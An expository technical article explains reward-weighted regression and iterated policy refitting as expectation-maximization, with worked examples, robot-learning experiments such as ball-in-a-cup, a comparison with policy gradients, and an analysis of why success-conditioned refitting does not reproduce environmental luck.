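# Reward-weighted regression and iterated refitting as expectation-maximization toward optimal policies

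## Background: policies, returns and expectation-maximization

Reward-weighted regression is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. It belongs to a family of methods that repeat the same three steps. These methods run the current decision rule many times and record its actions, then weight each run by how well it went or discard the failures, and then fit a new rule to the recorded actions, counting each in proportion to its weight. The next round starts with the new rule. The fitting step is ordinary supervised learning, like fitting a classifier to labeled examples. The procedure does not need a policy gradient, which is an estimate of how the average reward would respond to a small change in the rule's parameters.

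Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the theory behind the loop. They studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule for one-off choices that Hinton introduced in 1989, and showed that under certain conditions it is guaranteed to raise the average return, even though it can change the parameters by large amounts. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for models with unobserved variables. Peters and Schaal applied the idea to robot control in 2007, and *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces reward-weighted regression itself to that work. Their version covered only rewards that arrive immediately after an action. Wierstra and colleagues extended it to whole episodes, as did Kober and Peters separately. Versions of the loop are now common. Brun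 and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the examples of language models fine-tuned on the best of their own sampled answers and robots that practice a task and then train on the attempts that worked.

Repeated refitting can bring a rule close to the best one available, even though each round only imitates behavior produced by the rule that needs improving. This is surprising because fitting a rule to recorded behavior normally produces a copy of that behavior at best. A case with a single choice helps explain it. Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 30%, and the starting rule picks each half of the time. In 100 runs, A yields about 45 successes and B about 15, so a rule fitted to the 60 successful runs picks A 75% of the time, and the success rate rises from 60% to 75%. The next round raises A's share to 90% and the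 success rate to 84%. Each further round triples the odds in favor of A.

The result is harder to predict when the agent makes many decisions in a row, with chance events in between. Successful runs then contain good luck as well as good choices, and fitting to them as if the agent could cause the luck would be the error called optimism.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that state s′ follows. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Brun and Sun use finite sets of states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. In their setup, a run ends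 when it enters an absorbing state, which no action can leave and which gives zero reward.

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the total reward along the way, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G(τ) = R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. We can also interpret discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at each step, which will be useful below.

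The usual aim is to maximize the expected return J(π), the average of G(τ) over the policy's own random choices and over the environment's chance events. Two further averages break this objective down by state. The state value V(s) is the expected return of a run that starts in state s and follows the policy π throughout. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the run starts in s with action a and follows π from then on. Each determines the other:

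V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

The two-action example has only one state where the policy makes a choice. The action values are 0.9 and 0.3, and the state value under the starting policy is their average, 0.6. Shifting the policy toward A raises the state value but leaves the action values unchanged, because no further actions follow. In longer problems the action values change too, since Q depends on what the policy does later.

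The probability of a whole trajectory is a product with one policy term and one transition term per step. Collecting the terms of each kind gives

p(τ|π) = [ p(s₀) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ] × [ ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Everything in the left bracket belongs to the environment, including the probability p(s₀) of the starting state. The right bracket belongs to the agent. A change of policy alters only the right bracket, so when one compares the probability of the same trajectory under two policies, the transition terms cancel and only the ratio of action probabilities remains. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

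log p(τ|π) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Only the last sum depends on the policy, so one can fit a policy to recorded trajectories without knowing the transition probabilities.

### Expectation-maximization

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave EM its name and its general theory, after other statisticians had proposed it many times for special cases. The method fits a model when some of the relevant data are missing. Write x for the observed data, z for the hidden variables and θ for the model's parameters. The goal is the θ under which the observed data are most probable, in other words the maximum of the log-likelihood

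ℓ(θ) = log p(x|θ) = log Σ p(x,z|θ), summing over all values of z.

The sum inside the logarithm makes this expression hard to maximize. The best θ would often be a simple proportion or average if z were observed, but it rarely is when z is hidden.

An example from the 1977 paper shows how to get around this. A sample of 197 animals falls into four categories with counts 125, 18, 20 and 34, and a genetic model gives these categories the probabilities 1/2 + θ/4, (1 − θ)/4, (1 − θ)/4 and θ/4. The first category mixes animals from two sources, one with probability 1/2 and one with probability θ/4, and the data do not show how the 125 divide between them. With an initial guess of θ = 0.5, a fifth of the 125, or 25 animals, is expected to come from the second source. If this figure is treated as an observation, the best estimate of θ is the proportion (25 + 34) / (25 + 34 + 18 + 20), or about 0.608.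 With θ = 0.608 the expected split changes slightly, and the next estimate is 0.624. The estimates converge to 0.6268, with each round leaving about 13% of the previous error.

To see why such a procedure climbs, take any probability distribution q(z) over the hidden variables. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Applied to the log-likelihood, it gives a lower bound F:

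ℓ(θ) = log Σ q(z) [p(x,z|θ) / q(z)] ≥ Σ q(z) log [p(x,z|θ) / q(z)] = F(q,θ).

The size of the gap has a name of its own. The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if some value has positive probability under q but zero probability under p. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the first round of the example above, the divergence of the new policy (75% and 25%) from the old one (50% and 50%) is about 0.131 in natural logarithms, while the divergence of the old policy from the new one is about 0.144.

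With this definition the bound takes the form from which Teh, in *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, derives the E-step:

F(q,θ) = ℓ(θ) − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z|x,θ) ).

The E-step holds θ fixed and chooses q. The best choice is q(z) = p(z|x,θ), the distribution of the hidden variables given the data and the current parameters, because it makes the divergence zero and the bound equal to the log-likelihood. The M-step holds q fixed and moves the parameters to a new value θ′ that maximizes F. In the form of F derived earlier from Jensen's inequality, only the term Σ q(z) log p(x,z|θ′) depends on θ′, so the M-step is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to completed data, in which each possible completion z has weight q(z). The loop described at the start has the same structure, since it infers weights and then fits to the weighted cases.

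A short chain shows that a full round never lowers the likelihood:

ℓ(θ) = F(q,θ) ≤ F(q,θ′) ≤ ℓ(θ′).

The equality holds because the E-step closes the gap at the old parameters. The first inequality holds because the M-step maximizes F, and the second because F is a lower bound on the log-likelihood for all parameters. Neath (2012), in *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, proves the slightly stronger result that the log-likelihood rises by at least as much as the weighted fit improves. Any θ′ that raises F preserves the chain, even if it doesn't maximize F, and Dempster and colleagues call this version generalized EM. This matters for neural networks, where training usually stops well before an exact optimum. EM also has no step size to tune, and a single round may move the parameters a long way.

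EM never decreases the likelihood, but it may not reach the maximum. If the parameters converge, then under mild smoothness conditions they converge to a stationary point, where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. This is because the log-likelihood is the sum of F and the divergence, and both have zero slope at the limit: F because of the M-step, and the divergence because it is at its minimum. A stationary point may be the global maximum, a lower local maximum or a saddle point, and Neath notes that there are examples of EM converging to each of the last two. Dempster and colleagues expected saddle points to be rare in applications, since a small random disturbance sends the iterations away from one. A small disturbance does not do the same at a local maximum. In separate 1983 papers, Boyles and Wu worked out additional conditions that guarantee convergence to a unique maximum. Showing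 that a policy problem meets such conditions requires an argument about policies, because it does not follow from EM.

### Reward as the probability of success

EM maximizes likelihoods, and an expected return is not obviously a likelihood. The link is a device that Cooper used in 1988 and that Dayan and Hinton brought to reinforcement learning. Introduce a binary variable Y, with Y = 1 for "success", and let the probability of success be proportional to reward. For a single choice with rewards r(a) between 0 and 1, set p(Y = 1|a) = r(a). The overall probability of success is then

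p(Y = 1|π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a),

which is the expected reward. For whole trajectories with non-negative returns, divide by an upper limit on the return, G_max, so that p(Y = 1|τ) = G(τ)/G_max. Summing over trajectories gives

p(Y = 1|π) = Σ p(τ|π) G(τ)/G_max = J(π)/G_max.

Neither the constant G_max nor taking the logarithm changes which policy is best, so the policy with the highest expected return also makes the event Y = 1 most probable. In EM terms, the trajectory is the hidden variable and the policy supplies the parameters. We treat Y = 1 as the observed data, even if no success has actually been observed.

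In some problems, Y is a real event. If the reward is 1 when a run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, then Y is whether the run succeeds, V(s) is the probability of success from state s, and weighting by reward means keeping only the successful runs.

To handle discounted rewards over many steps, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning* (Vlassis and Toussaint, 2009) builds on a 2006 result by Toussaint and Storkey and lets a run stop at a random time T, which has probability (1 − γ)γᵀ. Only the reward at the stopping time determines the chance of success. Each stopping time is less likely than the one before by exactly the discount factor, so the probability of success is (1 − γ) J(π), which is again proportional to the expected return. This model uses samples inefficiently because it ignores every reward before the last, so the paper replaces it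 with a second model that has a proportional likelihood but uses all the rewards along the way.

The likelihood equals the expected return, up to a constant, because the probability of success is proportional to reward. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) instead defines a similar binary variable at every step with probability exp(r), where r is the reward at that step and must not be positive. The probability that every step of a trajectory counts as a success is then the exponential of its total reward. Averaging this exponential over chance events differs from averaging the return, because a rare but excellent outcome can dominate the average of the exponential.

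This loop raises the questions of whether each refit increases the expected return, where the sequence of policies ends, and what quantity it has maximized by then. The ascent property of EM partly answers the first question, but it presupposes an exact E-step, and real runs provide only a finite sample. General EM theory guarantees only that the endpoint is a stationary point, and this limitation matters in practice. Vlassis and Toussaint tested their sampled version of EM on a small problem, a chain of states in which one action in five, on average, is flipped at random. With 50 trajectories per round, all five runs reached the optimal policy, but with about 10 per round, the procedure often settled on a worse one.

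## Refitting a policy to its own rewarded samples as EM

### A lower bound on the expected return

To apply EM to a policy, take the trajectory as the hidden variable and the logarithm of the expected return as the quantity to raise. Write θ for the parameters of the current policy and θ′ for those of a possible successor. Assume that no return is negative and that the current policy earns something on average, so that J(θ) > 0. The target is then

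log J(θ′) = log Σ p(τ|θ′) G(τ), summing over all trajectories.

For any auxiliary distribution q(τ) over trajectories with positive return, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound of the same form as in general EM:

log J(θ′) = log Σ q(τ) [p(τ|θ′) G(τ) / q(τ)] ≥ Σ q(τ) log [p(τ|θ′) G(τ) / q(τ)] = F(q,θ′).

Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, state this bound for every choice of q and every setting of the parameters. The E-step picks the q that closes the gap at the current parameters. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when the ratio in square brackets is the same for every trajectory, and this leaves only one candidate:

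q(τ) = p(τ|θ) G(τ) / J(θ).

A run with twice the average return is therefore twice as probable under q as under the policy itself, and a run with zero return has probability zero under q. Sampling runs from the current policy and weighting each one by its return avoids having to compute q explicitly.

The M-step holds q fixed and chooses θ′. Since the transition terms do not depend on θ′, the part of the bound that matters is, up to the constant factor 1/J(θ),

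L(θ′) = E[ G(τ) Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ′) ], averaging over runs of the current policy θ.

With sampled runs, the average over runs replaces the expectation. Maximizing L is then a maximum-likelihood fit to the recorded actions, with each action weighted by its run's return. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, describe the same step as matching the new policy's trajectories to the reward-weighted old ones by minimizing a KL divergence. The reward-weighted distribution is the first argument, so the divergence is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that appears in a rewarded run. The fit therefore spreads probability over all rewarded actions, including those with small rewards.

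The guarantee follows by subtraction. The bound equals log J at θ and lies at or below it everywhere else, so

log J(θ′) − log J(θ) ≥ F(q,θ′) − F(q,θ) = [L(θ′) − L(θ)] / J(θ).

If the new parameters give the weighted actions at least as high a log-likelihood as the old ones did, the expected return cannot fall. This holds whether the policy is a table, a straight line or a neural network too small for the task, because the old policy is always one of the candidates, so maximizing L cannot lower it. The argument requires exact expectations, however. With a finite sample, the fit raises an estimate of L, and the true L may fall.

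The guaranteed gain is usually smaller than the actual one. In the earlier two-action example, the first refit raises the success rate from 60% to 75%. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.131, which guarantees a success rate of only 68.4%.

### Single choices: relative payoffs and weighted regression

When the agent makes a single choice from a list of actions, the M-step has an explicit solution:

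π′(a) = π(a) r(a) / Σ π(b) r(b), summing over all actions b.

The new probability of an action is its share of the total payoff, which explains the name of Hinton's relative payoff procedure. The rule can also train a group of independent on-off units that share one reward, by setting each unit's new probability of being on to the payoff earned while it was on, divided by the total payoff. The EM bound holds at any distance from the current parameters, so it covers the large changes that Dayan and Hinton allow for, which a proof for small steps would not.

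An example with two independent on-off units shows how the guarantee works for a limited class of policies. The reward is 1 when the units agree and 0 when they disagree. If each unit is on 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.52. Both units are on in 69% of rewarded outcomes and both are off in the rest. Independent units cannot reproduce this pattern, but the best fit turns each one on 69% of the time, which still raises the expected reward to 0.574. If both units start at exactly 50%, however, the update changes nothing and the expected reward stays at 0.5, half of what is attainable. The guarantee allows this because it only rules out a decrease.

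Peters and Schaal (2007) brought the method to continuous actions in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. Their problem was to steer a robot arm whose task is set in the coordinates of the hand while the commands go to the joints. An arm with more joints than the task requires can produce the same hand movement with infinitely many commands. The reward therefore penalizes effort, using the negative of a weighted squared distance between the command and a resting command. Each command receives its reward at once, so Dayan and Hinton's framework applies without any treatment of delayed effects.

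The policy draws the command from a normal distribution whose mean φ(s)ᵀθ is a linear function of features φ(s) of the state. The logarithm of a normal density is a negative squared error plus terms that do not depend on the mean, so the M-step for θ becomes weighted least squares:

θ′ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY.

Each row of Φ holds the features of a visited state, the matching row of Y holds the command that the robot tried there, and the diagonal matrix W holds the weights. The M-step regresses Y on Φ using these weights, which gives reward-weighted regression its name. It also re-estimates the spread of the normal distribution from the weighted errors, so exploration narrows as the well-rewarded commands become more alike. Since the rewards are negative, Peters and Schaal turn them into positive weights with an exponential function and refit its one parameter in every round, which can also change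 what the loop maximizes.

Least squares averages commands, which is a problem here because two different commands may both move the hand correctly while the command halfway between them does not. Peters and Schaal solve this by dividing the arm's positions and velocities into small regions, each with its own linear controller. Within a region, the hand's acceleration depends almost linearly on the command, so an average of valid commands is also valid.

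They tested the method on two simulated arms, starting with data from random movements. After about two hours of real-time training, the commands for a three-joint arm were almost identical to the analytically optimal ones. After about six hours, a seven-joint arm followed the desired path almost as accurately, but its commands were further from the optimum. Work on the physical arm was still in progress, so these results show that the regression can find a known solution in simulation, but are little evidence of how well it handles wear, delays or sensor noise.

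### Sequences: which rewards count for which actions

In a longer task, an action affects rewards many steps later. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, handled this with the random stopping time that makes the probability of success proportional to the discounted return. They treated the task as a mixture of finite-horizon problems, one for each possible length T. These problems share the same policy and dynamics, and each gives a reward only at its final step.

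Toussaint and Storkey assumed that the transition and reward probabilities are known, so their E-step needs no sampling. A forward pass computes the probability of each state after t steps, and a backward pass computes the probability of the final reward from each state with a given number of steps to go. Neither depends on the total length T, so one pass in each direction is enough for all the problems in the mixture. Together, the results give the action values Q(s,a) and state values V(s) of the current policy.

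In a longer report, Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, prove that the exact M-step for a policy stored as a table is

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s).

This update is the relative payoff procedure applied in every state, with the action value as the payoff. Toussaint and colleagues also describe a greedy alternative that gives all the probability in each state to the action with the highest Q. One greedy round is the same as a round of policy iteration, a classical planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to its best-valued actions. Repeating the exact update with Q held constant would lead to the same greedy policy. The slower, exact update is the useful one for an agent that learns from its own runs, because weighted samples can approximate it without estimating Q, whereas the greedy rule requires an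 estimate of Q for every action.

In a maze of 100 by 100 cells, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction, five updates of the greedy version produced the same choices as value iteration and policy iteration in all the states the agent was likely to visit. It also needed fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities. Toussaint and Storkey caution against giving this difference much weight, since their planner used the known starting state and the standard methods could do something similar.

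The mixture also leads to different weights from the bound on whole trajectories. In the objective L, the weight of an action is the return of the whole run, including rewards that arrived before the action. In the mixture, the hidden variable is a pair: the time t of a reward and the part of the trajectory up to that time. The E-step gives each pair a probability proportional to γᵗrₜ times the probability of that part of the trajectory, where rₜ is the reward at time t. The reward therefore adds weight only to actions taken up to time t. Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, regroup the resulting sum by action. Leaving aside their correction for sampling runs of random length, the new objective is

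L₂(θ′) = E[ Σₜ (γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + …) log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ′) ].

The weight of an action is now the discounted reward still to come. Its average is the action value Q multiplied by a discount factor for the time of the action, and Furmston and Barber (2012), in *A Unifying Perspective of Parametric Policy Search Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, write the M-step directly in terms of Q. Both L and L₂ come from valid lower bounds, so with exact expectations neither can lower the expected return. They generally produce different policies, however. For a table, a short calculation shows that weighting by the whole return gives

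π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) + c(s)],

where c(s) is a non-negative amount that reflects the reward already collected on the way to s. Since c(s) is the same for all actions, it does not alter their ranking, but it makes their weights more alike. Suppose that the agent in the two-action example always receives a reward of 1 before it chooses. With the reward still to come as the weight, the first refit still raises the better action's share to 75%. With the whole return, the average weights are 1.9 and 1.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, and the share rises only to 59%. If the earlier reward varies from run to run, the whole return also adds noise to the weights. The two weightings coincide when the only reward comes at the end of the run.

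Kober and Peters give a shorter but less general argument for weighting actions by the reward still to come. They start from the whole return and drop the earlier rewards, on the grounds that an action cannot influence a reward that precedes it, so the terms for earlier rewards average to zero. This is correct for the slope of L at the current parameters, because the average of ∇ log π(a|s; θ) over actions drawn from the same policy is zero. But a full M-step moves to new parameters θ′, where the average of ∇ log π(a|s; θ′) over the old policy's actions is generally not zero. The mixture bound justifies dropping the earlier rewards in that case.

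### PoWER and the ball-in-a-cup experiment

Kober and Peters tested episodic reward-weighted regression, which extends the original method directly to whole episodes, on two simulated reaching tasks. Averaged over 20 learning runs, it performed worse than all four of the other algorithms they tried, including an ordinary policy gradient.

They saw several problems with its exploration, which adds independent noise to the action at every time step. The variance of the updates grows with the number of steps. A robot's motors and inertia smooth out rapid changes, so much of the noise has no effect on the movement, and the jerky commands can damage the hardware. Their alternative is PoWER, short for Policy Learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns. It keeps the EM update but adds the noise to the policy's parameters, so that the size of the disturbance depends on the state. With a single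 parameter and a disturbance εₜ at time t, the update is

θ′ = θ + Σ Qₜ εₜ / Σ Qₜ, summing over all time steps of all runs,

where Qₜ is the sampled reward still to come. The parameter moves by the weighted average of the disturbances, and those that preceded high rewards count most. PoWER also reuses earlier runs, correcting their weights for the change of policy, and discards all but the best ones. Kober and Peters introduce this filter as a heuristic, and the proof of steady improvement does not cover it.

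PoWER performed best in the simulated comparisons, and Kober and Peters then used it to teach a real seven-joint robot arm to play ball-in-a-cup. A ball hangs on a 40-centimeter string from a cup at the end of the arm, and the robot has to swing the ball up and catch it. The movement lasts about three seconds. The policy had 31 adjustable parameters per joint, 217 in all. A person first guided the arm through the movement once, and Kober and Peters fitted the starting policy to this demonstration. This policy reproduced the motion fairly accurately, but the ball missed the cup by several centimeters.

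A stereo camera system tracked the ball to determine the reward. When the ball passed rim height on its way down, the reward was an exponentially decreasing function of the squared distance between the ball and the center of the cup, and at all other times it was zero. The demonstration was good enough to bring the ball above the rim in every run, so each attempt earned at least a small reward and the robot could compare attempts from the start.

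The robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 attempts. It succeeded regularly after about 75, and after 100 it caught the ball every time. Kober and Peters plot the average over 20 learning runs. They estimate that nine-year-old children first succeed after about 35 attempts but do not reach a comparable success rate. However, they call the comparison contrived because a robot can repeat a movement far more precisely than a person.

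The experiment shows that weighted refitting can tune hundreds of parameters in about a hundred trials on a physical machine. Much of this efficiency came from the demonstration, which started the search close to a solution. The experiment also does not isolate the EM update as the cause of success, since PoWER was the only algorithm tested. Kober and Peters report that methods with independent noise at every step had proved too fragile for this task, which suggests that the change in exploration mattered at least as much as the change in the update.

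PoWER also assumes that all runs have the same length. The Monte Carlo EM algorithm of Vlassis and colleagues removes this assumption by drawing each run's length from a geometric distribution. Setting the length to a constant and dropping the discount recovers PoWER exactly. In their tests, PoWER always worked with some constant length, but that length was hard to find and depended on the task and even on the starting parameters.

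### Comparison with the policy gradient

The policy gradient and the EM update use the same information from the same runs. For the whole return, the gradient of the expected return is

∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) ].

The gradient of L at θ′ = θ is the same expression, because the bound touches log J at the current parameters and never rises above it, and two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope at that point. Gradient ascent takes a short step up this slope, scaled by a learning rate, whereas EM moves to the maximum of the bound and so has no learning rate.

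The two-action case shows how the EM update differs from a gradient step. Suppose the policy has one parameter x, the log odds of the better action. When the policy chooses each action half the time, x is 0 and the slope of the success rate is 0.15. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves x to 0.15 and raises the better action's share to 54%. The EM update moves x to log 3, or about 1.10, and raises the share to 75%. When the share reaches 90%, the slope has fallen to 0.054, so a gradient step with the same learning rate moves x only about a third as far as before, while the EM update still adds about 1.10.

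With a single parameter, the two methods can differ only in the length of the step. With many parameters, they usually differ in direction as well, even though the slopes agree at the starting point. Furmston and Barber show that the EM step is

θ′ − θ = −H₂(θ)⁻¹ ∇J(θ) + terms of the order of the squared step length.

The matrix H₂ is a weighted sum of the second derivatives of log π(a|s; θ), where the weight of each state and action is its discounted frequency times its action value. Newton's method, which uses curvature to decide how far to move, would use the full matrix of second derivatives of J instead of H₂. EM therefore approximates a simplified Newton method with a step size of one. In the two-action case, the approximation gives a step of 1.0, while the exact step is 1.10. The approximation is exact when log π is a quadratic function of the parameters, as it is for the mean of a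 normal distribution with linear features and constant spread.

For many common policies, log π is concave in the parameters, so the approximate step is always in a direction that increases the objective. The exact M-step also does not depend on the units of the parameters, because the best-fitting policy is the same in any units. A plain gradient step does depend on them, so a poorly scaled parameter can slow the whole search.

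Kober and Peters found this useful on a simulated task in which a robot hits a hanging ball toward a target. They needed fewer iterations to find a good starting policy than to tune the learning rate of the gradient method they compared with PoWER. But a built-in step size of one is not necessarily the best. Furmston and Lever developed a method that uses H₂ with an adjustable step size and report that it performs significantly better than EM and a related gradient method on several difficult tasks.

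The advantage of EM also depends on getting close to the bound's maximum in each M-step. For a normal distribution with linear features, this means solving one system of linear equations, but a neural network has no such formula. Furmston and Barber point out that if the M-step then consists of a single gradient step, the method is gradient ascent again, with a learning rate to tune. Taking many small steps up the same bound avoids this but adds an inner loop, which they consider undesirable because it may require a lot of computation. This matters less when experience is scarce, since the inner loop reuses recorded runs. A robot that needs several seconds for each attempt has time for a good deal of computation between attempts.

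A full M-step also fits the policy to chance features of the latest sample. To reduce this effect, Vlassis and Toussaint maximize a running average of the weighted log-likelihoods from successive rounds, giving the newest round weight α, between 0 and 1, and the previous average weight 1 − α. The user must again choose a rate, but this one controls how quickly old runs lose influence, not how far the parameters move. General results show that, under suitable conditions, EM with such averaging converges to a local maximum even if the number of runs per round never grows. Vlassis and Toussaint did not prove that their algorithm meets those conditions.

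## Why refitting does not copy the environment's luck

The E-step weights each run as a whole, including what the environment did. A high-return run usually contains lucky events as well as good decisions, and its weight does not separate the two. Even so, the EM bound guarantees that an exact refit does not lower J, the average return in the real environment, where lucky events are no more common than before.

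Suppose a task has a single decision, between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action ends the run and succeeds with probability 0.5. The gamble leads with probability 0.1 to a winning state, from which every run succeeds, and otherwise to a losing state, from which none do. The starting policy picks each action half the time. In 100 runs it gets about 25 successes from the safe action and 5 from the gamble, so its success rate is 0.30.

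### How success selects for luck

Suppose we keep only the 30 successful runs. All five gambles among them led to the winning state, so anyone who saw only these runs would conclude that the gamble always works. The safe action also appears to work every time.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion. In a task without discounting, where each run either succeeds or fails, V and Q are probabilities of success. Among successful runs, the probabilities of actions and of next states are

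π(a|s, success) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s)

P(s′|s,a, success) = P(s′|s,a) V(s′) / Q(s,a).

The first formula gives the distribution of the agent's actions, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls the success-conditioned policy. It is the same as the exact M-step for a policy stored as a table. The second formula describes the environment. For the gamble, Q is 0.1 and the winning state has V = 1, so the probability of the winning state rises from 0.1 to 1. If the starting state is random, selection also favors the starting states from which success is easy.

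Optimism is the error of treating the favorable chance events in successful runs as if the agent could cause them. It means predicting the result of an action with P(s′|s,a, success) instead of the true dynamics P(s′|s,a). Levine describes this as assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with such control would remove the unlikely but disastrous outcomes of risky actions, so a policy based on this assumption takes too many risks.

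### Why the luck drops out of the fit

The M-step looks for the policy whose runs most resemble the successful ones, as measured by the KL divergence of the successful runs from the runs of a candidate policy θ′. This divergence splits into two parts:

KL = C + E[ Σₜ log ( π(aₜ|sₜ, success) / π(aₜ|sₜ; θ′) ) ]

C = E[ log ( p(s₀|success) / p(s₀) ) + Σₜ log ( P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ, success) / P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ) ],

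where both averages are over successful runs. C measures how lucky the starting states and transitions were. It does not contain θ′, because the policy has no parameters for the environment's behavior. The M-step can change how often the agent gambles but not how often a gamble wins.

In the example, the divergence of the successful runs from all runs of the starting policy is 1.204 nats, of which 0.961 comes from luck and 0.243 from the choice of action. The refit reduces the action part to zero and leaves the luck part unchanged.

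In *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems*, Furmston and Barber (2012) show the same separation for general rewards. Their reward-weighted distribution over trajectories includes the transition probabilities, but the M-step maximizes a sum of only log π(a|s) terms. For a policy stored as a table, the fit therefore needs only weighted counts of the actions taken in each state.

Luck still affects the fit, because it determines which runs are available to count. The starting policy gambled about 50 times, and 45 of those runs failed. Filtering removed the failures, leaving only 5 gambles alongside 25 safe actions, so the refitted policy gambles 5/30, or 1/6, of the time. The gamble's failures therefore lower its probability in the refitted policy, even though every gamble in the filtered data won.

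The same holds when the weight is the reward still to come instead of a yes-or-no result. Luck may account for much of a single run's weight, but the weights for action a in state s average to Q(s,a), which covers all the next states that the true dynamics allow, including bad ones.

### Why each round has to earn the luck again

The refitted policy then collects new runs in the real environment, where the gamble still wins only 10% of the time. Repeating the procedure gives the following results.

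| Number of refits | Gamble's share of choices | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 1/26 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 1/126 | 0.497 |

Each refit divides the odds of gambling by five, because the safe action is five times as likely to succeed. This agrees with Brun and Sun's general formula, in which an action's probability after several exact refits is proportional to its initial probability times the product of its action values in all rounds so far. Although every run in the filtered data succeeded, the true success rate approaches only 0.5, the best any policy can achieve here.

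The table assumes exact averages, but a real sample may be luckier. Suppose the first 50 gambles produce 10 wins instead of 5. With 25 successes from the safe action, the gamble's share after the refit is 10/35, or 29%, instead of 17%. In the next 100 runs, the new policy gambles about 29 times and wins about 3 times, while the safe action succeeds about 36 times. The gamble's share then falls to about 7%. The early luck still leaves the odds of gambling twice as high as they would otherwise be, but each later round divides those odds by five on average. To keep its share, the gamble would have to keep winning as often as the safe action succeeds.

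Vlassis and Toussaint's chain experiment is a small test of this with several decisions in a row. Some runs succeeded because of a randomly flipped action, and the procedure passed the test when each round had enough runs.

### Two distributions of states

Russo warns against confusing the states the old policy visited in its successful runs with those the success-conditioned policy will visit. The successful runs reflect both the old policy's better choices and lucky draws from the environment, and the new policy can repeat only the choices.

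In the gamble task, the winning state appears in 1/6 of the starting policy's successful runs. The refitted policy gambles 1/6 of the time and wins one gamble in ten, so it reaches the winning state in only 1/60 of its runs. It reaches the losing state in 15% of its runs, although none of the successful runs contained that state. Using the successful runs to predict the new policy's outcomes would therefore overestimate its wins by gambling tenfold and predict no losses.

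The two distributions coincide when transitions are deterministic and all runs start in the same state. Each action then has only one possible next state, so selecting for success cannot make that state more likely. Since the refitted policy takes each action as often as the successful runs did, it reproduces their distribution. If success depends only on the final state, a single exact refit then makes every run succeed. In the gamble task, the first refit brings the success rate only to 0.433, entirely because the policy cannot repeat the luck in the successful runs.

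Russo's example of a deterministic environment is text generation by a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, which the fit can change. But if the prompts vary, easy prompts are still overrepresented among the successful runs, so the two distributions agree for each prompt but not over all prompts combined.

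The distinction matters most when the fit is imperfect. The training loss weights an error at a state by how often the successful runs visited that state, but the harm to performance depends on how often the new policy visits it. If bad luck often leads to a state from which recovery is difficult, the successful runs contain few examples of what to do there. Russo's bound on the resulting performance loss includes a factor for the mismatch between the two distributions of visited states, and this factor is 1 when they are the same.

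*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* describes a related effect for models that cannot fit every state separately. Such a model must make errors in some states, and the fit weights each state in proportion to its number of visits times V(s). States that runs reach through good luck tend to have high values, so they influence the fit more than their frequency alone would make them. The model may therefore fit lucky situations well and unlucky ones poorly.

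### Planning with successful trajectories as a forecast

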